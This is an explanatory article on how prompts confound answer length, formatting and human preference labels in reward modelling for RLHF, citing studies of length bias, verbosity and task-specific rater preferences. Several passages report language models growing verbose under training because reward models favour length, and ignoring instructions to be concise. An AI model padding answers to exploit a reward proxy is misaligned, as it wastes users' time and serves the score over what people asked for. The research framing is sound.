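# How the Prompt Confounds Response Length, Style and Human Preference Labels

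## What does it mean for a prompt to confound length and preference?

A reward model is a program that scores an answer to a prompt. The prompt is the request a person gives to a language model, including any stated wishes about length, detail or format. Developers want language models to give answers that people like, but people cannot grade the millions of answers a model produces during training. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model on the reward model's scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

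Reward models often respond to measurable surface features of an answer, called response attributes, such as its word count, its number of lists or its amount of bold text. Length is the attribute researchers have studied most. Roughly speaking, the prompt confounds length and preference when it affects both how long the answers are and which answer a person will like. Length and preference can then be correlated even if nobody cares about length as such. For example, someone who asks for a two-week itinerary in Japan gets a long answer with headings, while someone who asks for the capital of Japan gets a sentence, and the two people also want different things from an answer. A stricter definition of confounding has to start from how the data are generated.

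### From comparisons to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard way to collect preference labels. A language model produces two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x. A rater reads both and picks one, and this choice is the preference label. Each record in the dataset contains the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer.

Practice varies around this recipe. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government arena that collects prompts and votes in French, and warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. Other datasets have no rater in the ordinary sense. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three datasets, including one that took its labels from upvotes on a technical question site and another whose preferred and rejected answers were generated automatically.

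To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while rewards of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all records. The loss on a record is 0.31 if the model gave the actual winner a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave the winner a 27% chance.

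The formula leaves the reward a peculiar freedom. Take any function c of the prompt alone and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

If a reward model adds 5 points to every answer about tax law, its predicted labels and fitting loss stay the same. Rewards of 2 and 1 become 7 and 6, but the predicted chance that the first answer is preferred is still 73%. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can therefore show how much better one is than another, but not how good they are overall.

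Rafailov and colleagues also show that the shift makes no difference to the language model that results from ideal training. Developers train it to earn high reward without straying too far from a starting model, and the best solution has the form

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model, β sets the price of straying from it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. A shift by c(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

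The shift does matter when comparing scores between prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to keep the best-scoring 30% of a pool of answers to many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This didn't change the ranking of answers within any prompt, but the average helpfulness of the kept answers fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

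Some prompts may raise the reward for every answer by the same amount, but this alone can't confound length and preference, because the increase applies to both answers in a pair and cancels out of the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make this point in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* about any prompt effect that is only added to the reward, though they hold that the prompt's effect is rarely that simple.

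### Length bias

A reward model has a length bias when its score changes with the length of an answer even though the quality stays the same. Shen, Zheng and colleagues gave an early description of this bias in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023). They scored 4,000 language model outputs with an ordinary reward model and found that the scores rose with length. When a plot like theirs pools answers to different prompts, some of the slope may come from the arbitrary shift c(x). Singhal and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their own data by sampling eight answers to the same prompt and correlating length with reward within each set. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, a dataset of questions with long answers and human labels.

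The human preference behind that figure was slight, with the longer WebGPT answer winning only 55.7% of comparisons. Yet training on the learned reward increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, about 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also trained a model with a reward based only on length. It beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. Automated judges decided these comparisons and may have had a length bias themselves.

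The formula for the trained model shows how a slight bias towards length in the reward can become a large one in the model's answers. Suppose the reward adds 0.1 for every 100 words and β is 0.1. If two answers are equally good but one is 300 words longer, the Bradley–Terry model gives the longer one a 57% chance of winning. Training multiplies the odds of producing the longer answer rather than the shorter one by e³, or about 20. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, stress that training responds to the size of reward differences, so two reward models that rank every pair alike can still produce different language models. Penalising length does not reliably solve the problem. In their experiment, a penalty shortened the answers as intended but left the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

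The bias no longer always favours long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, had a language model pad them from an average of 171 words to 477, and checked how often each version outscored an incorrect solution. All five reward models they tested showed some length-related bias. The older one gave padded solutions higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, gave them lower scores, sometimes so low that a short wrong solution outscored a long correct one.

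Human labels alone seldom show whether raters liked a response's length or something that came with it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines one preference dataset in which chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap that could come from a preference for length or for other features of longer answers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme case because it uses pairs with a known better answer, and that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the human comparisons. Raters picked the better answer 66.9% of the time, but a mild preference for length would have produced much the same figure as a mild preference for quality.

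### The prompt in a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from one thing to another when changing the first would change the second. In the graph for preference data, three arrows leave the prompt. One goes to the attributes of the answers, since a request for a checklist leads to answers with lists. Another goes to their content, including how correct and complete it is, since some questions are harder to answer correctly. The third goes to the standard the rater uses to judge them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this standard as a set of weights that depends on the request. For a factual question, accuracy weighs far more than politeness, so a wrong answer seldom wins by being polite.

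The attributes, the content and the standard all have arrows to the preference label. Attributes and content are also correlated, because a fuller explanation takes more words. Each record contains only one prompt but two answers, and the length gap is the difference between the answers' lengths.

Shen and colleagues instead treated length itself as the confounder in their graph. They allowed that length might correlate with the rest of the answer because the two share a cause, and in the graph used here the prompt is such a cause. The choice of confounder affects the remedy. If length is the confounder, it is natural to remove its influence from the reward, whereas if the prompt is, it makes more sense to hold the prompt fixed and measure what effect length still has.

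A **confounder** is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even when neither affects the other. Suppose raters score answers one at a time, out of 100. Easy factual questions get short, correct answers and high scores, while hard legal questions get long, flawed answers and low scores. When the scores are pooled, longer answers have lower scores, but only because the difficulty of the prompt affects both length and score.

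Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, block this route by comparing only answers to the same prompt (conditioning on the prompt). They analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to language models in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, each standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale, a stronger association than for any of the eleven other features they measured. Those features describe content only crudely, so some of the 5.56 points may reflect what the longer answers said rather than their length.

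The rater can be a common cause too. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts write niche questions that draw long answers full of jargon, and they like such answers more than lay users do. Expertise then influences both which answers appear in the data and how raters judge them. This can happen whenever raters write their own prompts.

A **mediator** is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Suppose a company updates its language model, and the new version explains more and wins more comparisons because its answers are longer. The update then affects the label through length, so adjusting for length removes part of the update's effect. That adjustment may be right if the extra words are padding and wrong if they are explanation. Lamparth and colleagues note that length mediates several mechanisms at once, which makes it hard to place in either category.

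An **effect modifier** changes the size or sign of another variable's effect. For example, in the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, the weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. The prompt can thus be both a confounder and an effect modifier in the same dataset, and correcting for one role does not correct for the other.

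### Counterfactual invariance

Many attempts to cure length bias aim, openly or not, at a reward that would stay the same if only the length of the answer changed. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave this aim a precise form. Let X be a text, f a program that predicts something from it, and Z a property that should not influence the prediction. Write X(z) for the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with everything else left alone. Then f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

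f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases of probability zero. Their running example is a program that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. If changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, the program is not invariant to sentiment. For a reward and length, the condition becomes r(x, y(ℓ)) = r(x, y(ℓ′)), where y(ℓ) is the answer as it would have been at length ℓ.

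Invariance in this sense differs from an absence of correlation. A reward that looks only at correctness will correlate with length wherever correct answers happen to run longer, and it is still invariant. (Invariance implies statistical independence only under particular assumptions about what causes what.)

Veitch and colleagues describe two ways that sentiment and helpful votes could become associated. The type of product may be a common cause, since books may attract positive reviews and people who buy books may also click "helpful" more often. Or an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. They think the analyst has to judge, for the use at hand, whether a predictor should ignore either association.

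The definition concerns texts nobody has seen, so no dataset can verify it directly. The padded mathematics solutions of Fein and colleagues come fairly close, because a solution can be made longer and still be correct. Direct verification is harder for open-ended writing. In a follow-up to the comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, the researchers generated new outputs to reverse which answer in a pair was longer, but they cautioned that regenerating a text to a target word count may also change its quality.

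### Three separate questions

One question is whether the prompt biases estimates of how length affects preference, making the measured effect differ from the true one. The cancellation in the Bradley–Terry model shows that pairing responses to the same prompt removes some of this bias, but leaves open what bias remains.

Whether the prompt changes the effect of length is a separate question from confounding, and it would remain open even if every estimate were unbiased. Suppose 100 extra words raise an answer's chance of winning by ten percentage points on half of all prompts and lower it by ten points on the other half. The average effect in a perfect experiment would correctly be zero, even though the effect is not zero for any individual prompt.

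Global invariance requires that changing only a response's length never change its reward, whatever the prompt. When someone asks for a summary in fifty words, a globally invariant reward gives the same score to a fifty-word summary and to the same summary stretched to five hundred. Measuring what raters do cannot by itself settle whether a reward should have this property. Fein and colleagues don't aim for it, and ask only that length not change the reward when correctness stays the same. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias but leaves open whether human preference is independent of length, since people sometimes explicitly ask for a longer answer.

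## How does a prompt shape the length and structure of the answers it gets?

A language model draws each answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt. If a developer changes only the prompt, any difference in average length that persists across many answers must come from the prompt. Showing that prompts affect length is therefore easy, but identifying which feature of a prompt is responsible is harder, because the type of task, its difficulty and the amount of detail requested tend to change together.

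### Task type

Average answer length varies a lot between benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) reports average lengths for seven benchmarks. Answers to LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, were 3.7 times as long as answers to MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Both benchmarks consist of coding tasks, so the broad type of task can't explain the gap. LiveCodeBench problems are harder, and their prompts are about ten times as long.

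The effect of task type also depends on the model. In *CASTILLO*, Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025) sampled ten answers to each prompt from 13 openly available models. Prompts about code generally drew longer answers than everyday instructions did, but they drew shorter ones from Google's Gemma models.

Neither comparison shows how much length a task needs. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough, and wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each ("George Orwell" for a question about who wrote *1984*). They then counted the extra characters that 76 models produced. Some of the prompts were vague messages such as "help", where a brief request for clarification would do. Others were factual questions or requests for one line of code. Three of the models show how little wordiness on one kind of prompt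 predicts wordiness on another:

| Model | Vague message | Factual question | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

*Median number of characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer, from Borisov and colleagues.*

The extra text often came with more structure. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter", while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added bulleted lists of facts. On requests for one line of code, much of the excess was headings, explanations and repeated code blocks. The count leaves out formatting symbols, so it measures only the words that accompany headings and lists.

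The layout of the prompt seems to matter less than what it asks for. *PromptResponse* (2026) compares five versions of a set of coding prompts, including versions in Markdown, JSON and YAML. Average answer length ranged only from 209 to 228 characters across the versions, with no statistically significant difference. Across individual prompts, the average ranged from 41 to 1,321 characters.

### Difficulty

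A harder problem usually takes more steps, and a model that writes out its working will write more. But length and errors go together on hard problems, so it isn't obvious whether the extra text comes from steps the problem requires or from faulty reasoning.

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, found a way to separate the effect of a question's difficulty on answer length from the effect of mistakes. They sampled ten answers to each question in two mathematics benchmarks from two small reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On questions from the harder benchmark, MATH, that both models got right every time, one of the models averaged 1,691 tokens per answer. On questions that it got right every time but the other model did not, it averaged 2,833. All of its answers in both groups were correct, so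 mistakes can't explain the extra length. The second group of questions probably needed more work.

This pattern did not hold for questions beyond the models' abilities. Answers to questions that neither model ever solved were sometimes shorter than answers to questions that one of them could solve. A model may stop early or fail to detect that a problem is hard, so length is a poor measure of difficulty for the hardest questions.

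#### Why wrong answers can be longer

On MATH, both models' incorrect answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while their correct answers averaged fewer than 3,000. Some of this gap comes from confounding by the prompt, because hard questions lead models to write longer answers and make more mistakes.

Length and accuracy are still associated among answers to the same question. When Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question by length, accuracy peaked at one of the four shortest ranks, and which one depended on the model and benchmark. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also holds the question fixed and finds that shorter reasoning tends to be more accurate for most of the models it studies. The association was stronger on harder mathematics questions.

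That paper attributes the association mainly to failed steps, meaning steps in a line of reasoning that the model later abandons. Suppose a model tries to solve the same equation twice. The first time, it picks a good substitution and finishes in ten lines. The second time, it picks a bad one, works for ten lines and starts again. Although the prompt is the same, the bad start is a common cause of the second attempt's extra length and its higher chance of error, so stopping the model after ten lines wouldn't make that attempt correct.

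Long answers can also be wrong because the model gets stuck repeating itself or reaches a length limit. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier training work in which most answers over the length limit were incorrect or repeated themselves endlessly. Su and colleagues capped sampled answers at about 8,000 tokens, so some of their long answers may have failed only because they reached the cap.

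#### Is there a best length for reasoning?

Many studies find that accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls, a pattern that the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes as common. How much we can conclude from this pattern depends on what the researchers held fixed.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's answers to 500 MATH problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Hard problems probably fill the longest groups, which may explain much of the drop. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy changed little with length and was still 84.4% in the longest group. The paper attributes this to the model's extra text, which mostly rechecks or restates its work without adding errors.

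Rescaling length separately for each problem gives a fairer comparison. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) does this for a 2024 mathematics competition, setting the shortest answer to each problem at 0 and the longest at 1. Accuracy still rose and then fell as answers got longer for two families of models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. This makes it much harder to explain the curve by difficulty alone, but false starts could still produce it.

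Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) came closest to an experiment in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained several versions of the same models with different length penalties and compared them on the same problems. On one competition, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base was right 24.7% of the time with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised version was right 19.5% of the time with answers of over 12,000 tokens. But for Qwen3-1.7B, the unpenalised version matched or slightly beat the best penalised one.

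Nohara and colleagues also looked at each problem's most common answer. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times, getting it right four times and giving a different wrong answer each of the other six times. The most common answer is correct, even though the model is right only 40% of the time. As reasoning got longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but individual answers varied more. So the best reasoning length for a single answer may be too short for a system that picks the most common of many answers.

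The length at which performance peaks also varies. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a different best length for each combination of task and model. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) finds that, in coding tasks, the relation between words per reasoning step and success varies with the model and the difficulty. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) ranks reply lengths separately for each model and instruction. On five of six tasks, performance was 10–50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies, but on the sixth it was lower.

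Most of these results concern the model's reasoning, which the reader may never see. Longer reasoning need not mean a longer final answer. When Borisov and colleagues counted only the final answer and averaged the three kinds of prompt equally, GPT-5.2 exceeded the shortest sufficient answer by 87 characters without its reasoning mode and by 90 with it. The peak in reasoning length is therefore weak evidence about how long an answer should be for its reader.

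#### Difficulty for the model and difficulty for the rater

Su and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by how often the model itself got it right. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* uses difficulty levels that people assigned. The two measures can disagree, since a problem that students find hard may be routine for a model trained on many like it.

How hard it is for a rater to tell which of two answers is better also differs from difficulty for the model. The mathematics studies avoid this problem by checking answers against known solutions. A model may easily translate a sentence into Finnish, but a rater who can't read Finnish will struggle to judge the result. Conversely, a model may fail to write a twelve-word sentence whose words start with consecutive letters of the alphabet, and a rater can spot the failure in seconds. Difficulty for the model affects the length and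 correctness of the answers, and difficulty for the rater affects how reliably the label tracks quality, so an analyst who adjusts for only one may leave the influence of the other in the data.

### Requested detail

Some prompts state a length, such as "in 300 words", and others imply one. A yes-or-no question calls for a short answer, and so does a remark that the user is reading on a phone.

The annotator guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a preference dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, define verbosity relative to what the prompt requests, including what it only implies. The scale runs up to 5, for answers with a lot of extra detail given that request. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. That longer answer would be succinct if the prompt had asked for an essay. Unlike a word count, this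 rating already takes the prompt into account.

Models follow implied requests only loosely. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compares the length of models' answers with reference answers, some of them written by people. The GPT-3 family mostly stayed within three times the reference length. Models from the GPT-4 and Llama 2 families mostly wrote three to ten times as much as the reference, and Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 often wrote more than ten times as much. The reference answers only approximate what users wanted, but a poor choice of reference is unlikely to explain such a large excess.

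Newer models haven't clearly improved on these older ones. Borisov and colleagues plotted excess length against release date for 57 models and found a slight upward trend (a correlation of 0.21), with large differences between models of the same age.

Models don't always follow explicit instructions either. Borisov and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 used more words than necessary about half the time on some tasks, even when told to be concise. The survey of reasoning models similarly describes models that keep reasoning after being told to answer directly. Developers can train models to follow length instructions more closely, and there are benchmarks that measure how well they do.

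A stated limit also changes what a difference in length means. Two answers that both follow the instruction "in 300 words" are almost the same length. If one runs to 500 words, it has also failed to follow the instruction, and a rater who rejects it may be doing so for that reason.

### How much of the variation lies between prompts?

Variation in length has two parts. Let L be the length of an answer and x the prompt. Then

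Var(L) = Var(E[L | x]) + E[Var(L | x)].

The first term measures how much the average length changes from prompt to prompt. The second measures how much answers to the same prompt differ in length, averaged over prompts. Suppose one prompt gets answers of 40 and 60 words and another gets answers of 480 and 520. The averages are 50 and 500, so the variance between prompts is 50,625. The variance within prompts is 100 for the first and 400 for the second, or 250 on average. More than 99% of the total variance is therefore between prompts.

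Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, provide the data for a rough estimate. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from two older models and found each prompt's median length. The "between" columns below give the average distance of these medians from one fixed length, which is the median for a separate set of prompts of the same kind. The "within" columns give the average distance of an answer's length from its own prompt's median. All figures are in tokens.

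| Prompts | Qwen 2.5 7B, between | Qwen 2.5 7B, within | Llama 3 8B, between | Llama 3 8B, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 60 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| Python exercises | 56 | 25 | 38 | 27 |
| Long documents | 146 | 57 | 96 | 56 |
| Real chats | 265 | 56 | 213 | 46 |

The spread between prompts was almost five times the spread within them in real chats, which mix greetings, factual questions and requests for essays. The ratio was less than two for school mathematics problems, which resemble one another.

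Squaring these average distances roughly converts them to variances. If both spreads have a similar shape, about 4% of the variance in the length of chat answers lies within prompts for either model, compared with 23% for Qwen and 29% for Llama in school mathematics. The true shares could be quite different, because a few very long answers add a lot to a variance. For some of the prompts Wang and colleagues plotted, the longest answer was three or four times the median length.

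The coding data in *PromptResponse* show the same pattern. For the plain version of the prompts, response length had a standard deviation of 152.6 characters overall and 44.4 within prompts. If the second figure describes a typical prompt's ten runs, roughly 8% of the variance is within prompts.

The split is very different when the prompts all set the same task. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, wording the request in ten ways and sampling 100 answers for each combination of model and wording. The wording accounted for only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, the choice of model for 51% and repeated sampling for 34%. The rest came from particular wordings affecting some models differently from others. The split therefore depends on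 the dataset, and these results are consistent with the chat figures because the wordings did not ask for different numbers of ideas.

Prompts also affect how much their answers vary in length. In the data of Perez-Ramirez and colleagues, the standard deviation in length across ten answers to the same prompt ranged from 7% to 45% of the average, depending on the model and dataset, and was especially high for several sets of coding prompts. Prompts that produce larger length gaps have more weight in any estimate of how length affects preference.

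In preference data, what a correlation with length can reveal depends on how much of the variation in length is between prompts and how much is among answers to the same prompt. In pooled scores of single chat answers, nearly all the variation comes from differences between prompts. When one model wrote both answers in a pair, the length gap comes from the small amount of variation among its answers to the same prompt. When two models wrote them, the gap also includes the difference in the models' usual lengths, which could be several hundred tokens in the data of Perez-Ramirez and colleagues. The models may also differ in accuracy and tone.

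## How does the prompt change what raters prefer?

The prompt affects preference labels even for the same pair of answers, because people want different things from a summary than from a short story. Human votes suggest that extra length and formatting help an answer more on some tasks than on others. However, most of this evidence is observational, and tasks also differ in the length and quality of their answers.

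### A reward that depends on prompt and answer together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this dependence with a model of latent features, which are properties of a text that influence its reward but that nobody may have labelled. Some features, written p here, belong to the prompt alone, such as its topic or type of task. The others, written q, describe the answer. Word count is the same whatever the prompt was, but nobody can tell whether an answer is correct or follows instructions without knowing the request. The reward depends on both sets of features:

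r(x, y) = R(p, q).

The model is useful because the same features recur across different texts. A reward model that has learned how raters weigh correctness against length in summaries can score a summary of an article that was not in its training data. This works only if the features capture everything that affects the reward. If raters care about completeness and the list of features omits it, a reward model may attribute the effect of completeness to length.

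A prompt effect that only adds to the reward cancels in a comparison, just as the shift c(x) did, but one that multiplies a feature of the answer does not. Let L be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and let p be 1 for a request to explain something and 0 for a factual question. Take the reward

R = 2p − 0.2L + 0.5pL.

The difference between two answers is then (−0.2 + 0.5p)(L₁ − L₂). The 2p term cancels, but p still changes the effect of length. If the first answer is 200 words longer, the difference is −0.4 on a factual question, and the longer answer has a 40% chance of winning. On a request for an explanation, the difference is 0.6, and the longer answer has a 65% chance.

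In the example that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give, q is how concise an answer is, and each task has its own best level of conciseness:

R = β₀(q − γ₀)² for summarisation,

R = β₁(q − γ₁)² for creative writing.

They expect γ₀ to be greater than γ₁, because a good summary is more concise than a good story. For γ₀ and γ₁ to be the best levels, β₀ and β₁ must be negative. If β₀ and β₁ were positive, the reward would be lowest at those levels and rise as answers moved away from them in either direction.

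To put numbers on this, let conciseness run from 0 to 10, with a best level of 8 for summaries and 3 for stories. Let β₀ be −0.1 and β₁ be −0.05, so that raters are more tolerant about the length of stories. On each task, a rater compares an answer with a conciseness of 7 to one with a conciseness of 4:

| Task | Reward of more concise answer | Reward of less concise answer | Chance that more concise answer wins |
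|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | −0.10 | −1.60 | 82% |
| Creative writing | −0.80 | −0.05 | 32% |

The difference in reward between two answers equals β(q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂ − 2γ). Since β is negative, the more concise answer gets the higher reward whenever the pair's average conciseness is below γ. The measured effect of conciseness therefore depends on which answers raters saw, as well as on the task. If every model writes summaries that are too long, raters will favour the more concise summary in almost every pair, and the data will contain little evidence that a summary can be too short.

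Human votes are consistent with a curve of this kind. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. Each standard deviation of extra length over the competing answer was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning when answers were shorter than the median, and 6.3% higher odds when they were longer. These estimates pool all tasks, so part of the contrast may come from differences between prompts that get short answers and prompts that get long ones. The curve may also help explain why length had such a large weight in the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, where the median answer had only 57 words, compared with 691 tokens in the French votes.

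### Requested detail

The prompt's effect on raters' preferences is clearest when it asks for a particular amount of detail. Suppose one answer explains photosynthesis in a single correct sentence and another covers both stages in 400 words. Most raters would choose the short answer if the user had asked for one sentence, but the long one if the user had asked for revision notes for a biology exam.

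The latent-feature model allows two descriptions of this swap. Length may have a negative weight under one request and a positive weight under the other, or a separate feature, how well the answer fits the requested length, may have the same weight under both. The two descriptions can predict the same labels, so whether the prompt changes the effect of length depends partly on which other features the analyst includes.

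Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, give an example in which the prompt only implies a length. It asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4, as judge, preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

Chen and colleagues looked for requests about length in the written feedback that people gave after each conversation. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. Each standard deviation increase in how often someone made such requests, net of requests for longer answers, was associated with a 0.78-point lower weight. The average weight was 5.56 points, so most of these people probably still rated longer answers higher. Because the comparison is between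 people, it suggests that some like brevity more than others do, but it doesn't show that one person's preference reverses when the request changes. The keyword rules used to find these requests missed roughly four in five of them, which may have weakened the association.

Prompts often don't say how much detail the user wants. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing models that search the web. They argue that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intent behind it. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from careless votes or differences in taste. But if two people can write the same prompt and want different answers, holding the prompt constant does not fully control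 for the standard they use to judge responses.

### Desirability and information

Longer answers often win even when the prompt doesn't ask for detail. In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed that this happens because longer answers contain more information. They treated an answer's quality as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by their definition doesn't depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which they measured by conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much varied content a text contains given the prompt.

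They tested the idea on 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each answer with a reference answer. GPT-4 was the judge and also wrote the reference answers. To change desirability, they told GPT-4 to write biased, illogical or toxic answers while keeping information mass roughly constant, and these answers won far less than half the time. They also pasted the same answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. Its win rate fell below 50%, so the judge was not simply rewarding word count.

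To change information mass, they asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers. They also wrote a longer instruction that asked for answers to be relevant and logical as well as detailed. For these three conditions, 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry judged the same comparisons:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate, AI judge | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% |
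| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% |

*Win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers, from Hu and colleagues.*

People disliked the concise answers even more than the AI judge did, so the appeal of detail isn't unique to AI judges. But these people were rating answers to prompts that others had written, and may have had little reason to care how long an answer takes to read.

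Longer answers also stopped winning more often beyond a certain length. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same instructions in five length ranges. The win rate given by the AI judge rose from 21% to 47%, 63% and 71% as the average length rose from 146 words to 355, 541 and 708, then fell to 67% at 913 words. Information mass was highest in the longest group, so it can't explain the drop. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. If so, desirability varies with length in practice, even though it is defined as independent of length.

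The peak at around 700 words is an average over the whole benchmark, which includes both the question about the tweet and requests for essays. Adding desirability to information mass also gives information the same weight on every prompt. The theory can explain why raters like detail, but not why they like it more on some prompts. That requires a weight that changes with the prompt, as in the model of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar.

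### Length and formatting by task

Miroyan and colleagues estimated how strongly length predicts people's votes on different tasks. They used a Bradley–Terry model with an added term for the difference in length. The coefficient on length was 0.334 across all prompts but 0.156 for factual lookups, such as who invented something. They conclude that users want less verbose answers to lookups than to other requests.

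The size of the difference between lookups and creative requests depends on how length is measured. Miroyan and colleagues based their method on the one that LMSYS (2024), the group that started the Chatbot Arena website, used to adjust its rankings for style. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that the LMSYS method uses relative differences, so the same gap in words counts for more between short answers. Lookup answers averaged 168 words, and creative writing answers averaged 423. A gap of 100 words is therefore about 30% of the combined length of two typical lookup answers, but only 12% for two typical pieces of creative writing. If Miroyan and colleagues kept this feature, 100 extra words may help about as much on a lookup as on a creative request, even though doubling a lookup answer's length helps less.

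For formatting, Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the French prompts into tasks and estimated the associations separately for each. Some of the results are below.

| Task | Votes | Bold text | Lists | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | +14.4%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | +3.8% | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +2.5% | +13.1%* |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | +34.7%* | +2.0% | −4.5% |
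| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.6% | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +12.1% | +23.2%* |

*Change in the odds of winning for each standard deviation by which one answer uses the feature more, from Zilinskas and colleagues. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval excludes zero.*

Code blocks (passages displayed as computer code) provide the clearest evidence that the task affects what raters prefer. Across all tasks, their association with winning was +0.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But answers with more code blocks did better on coding and translation requests and worse on writing requests. The advantage in translation is harder to explain, but it may arise because a block separates the translated text from the model's comments and makes it easier to copy.

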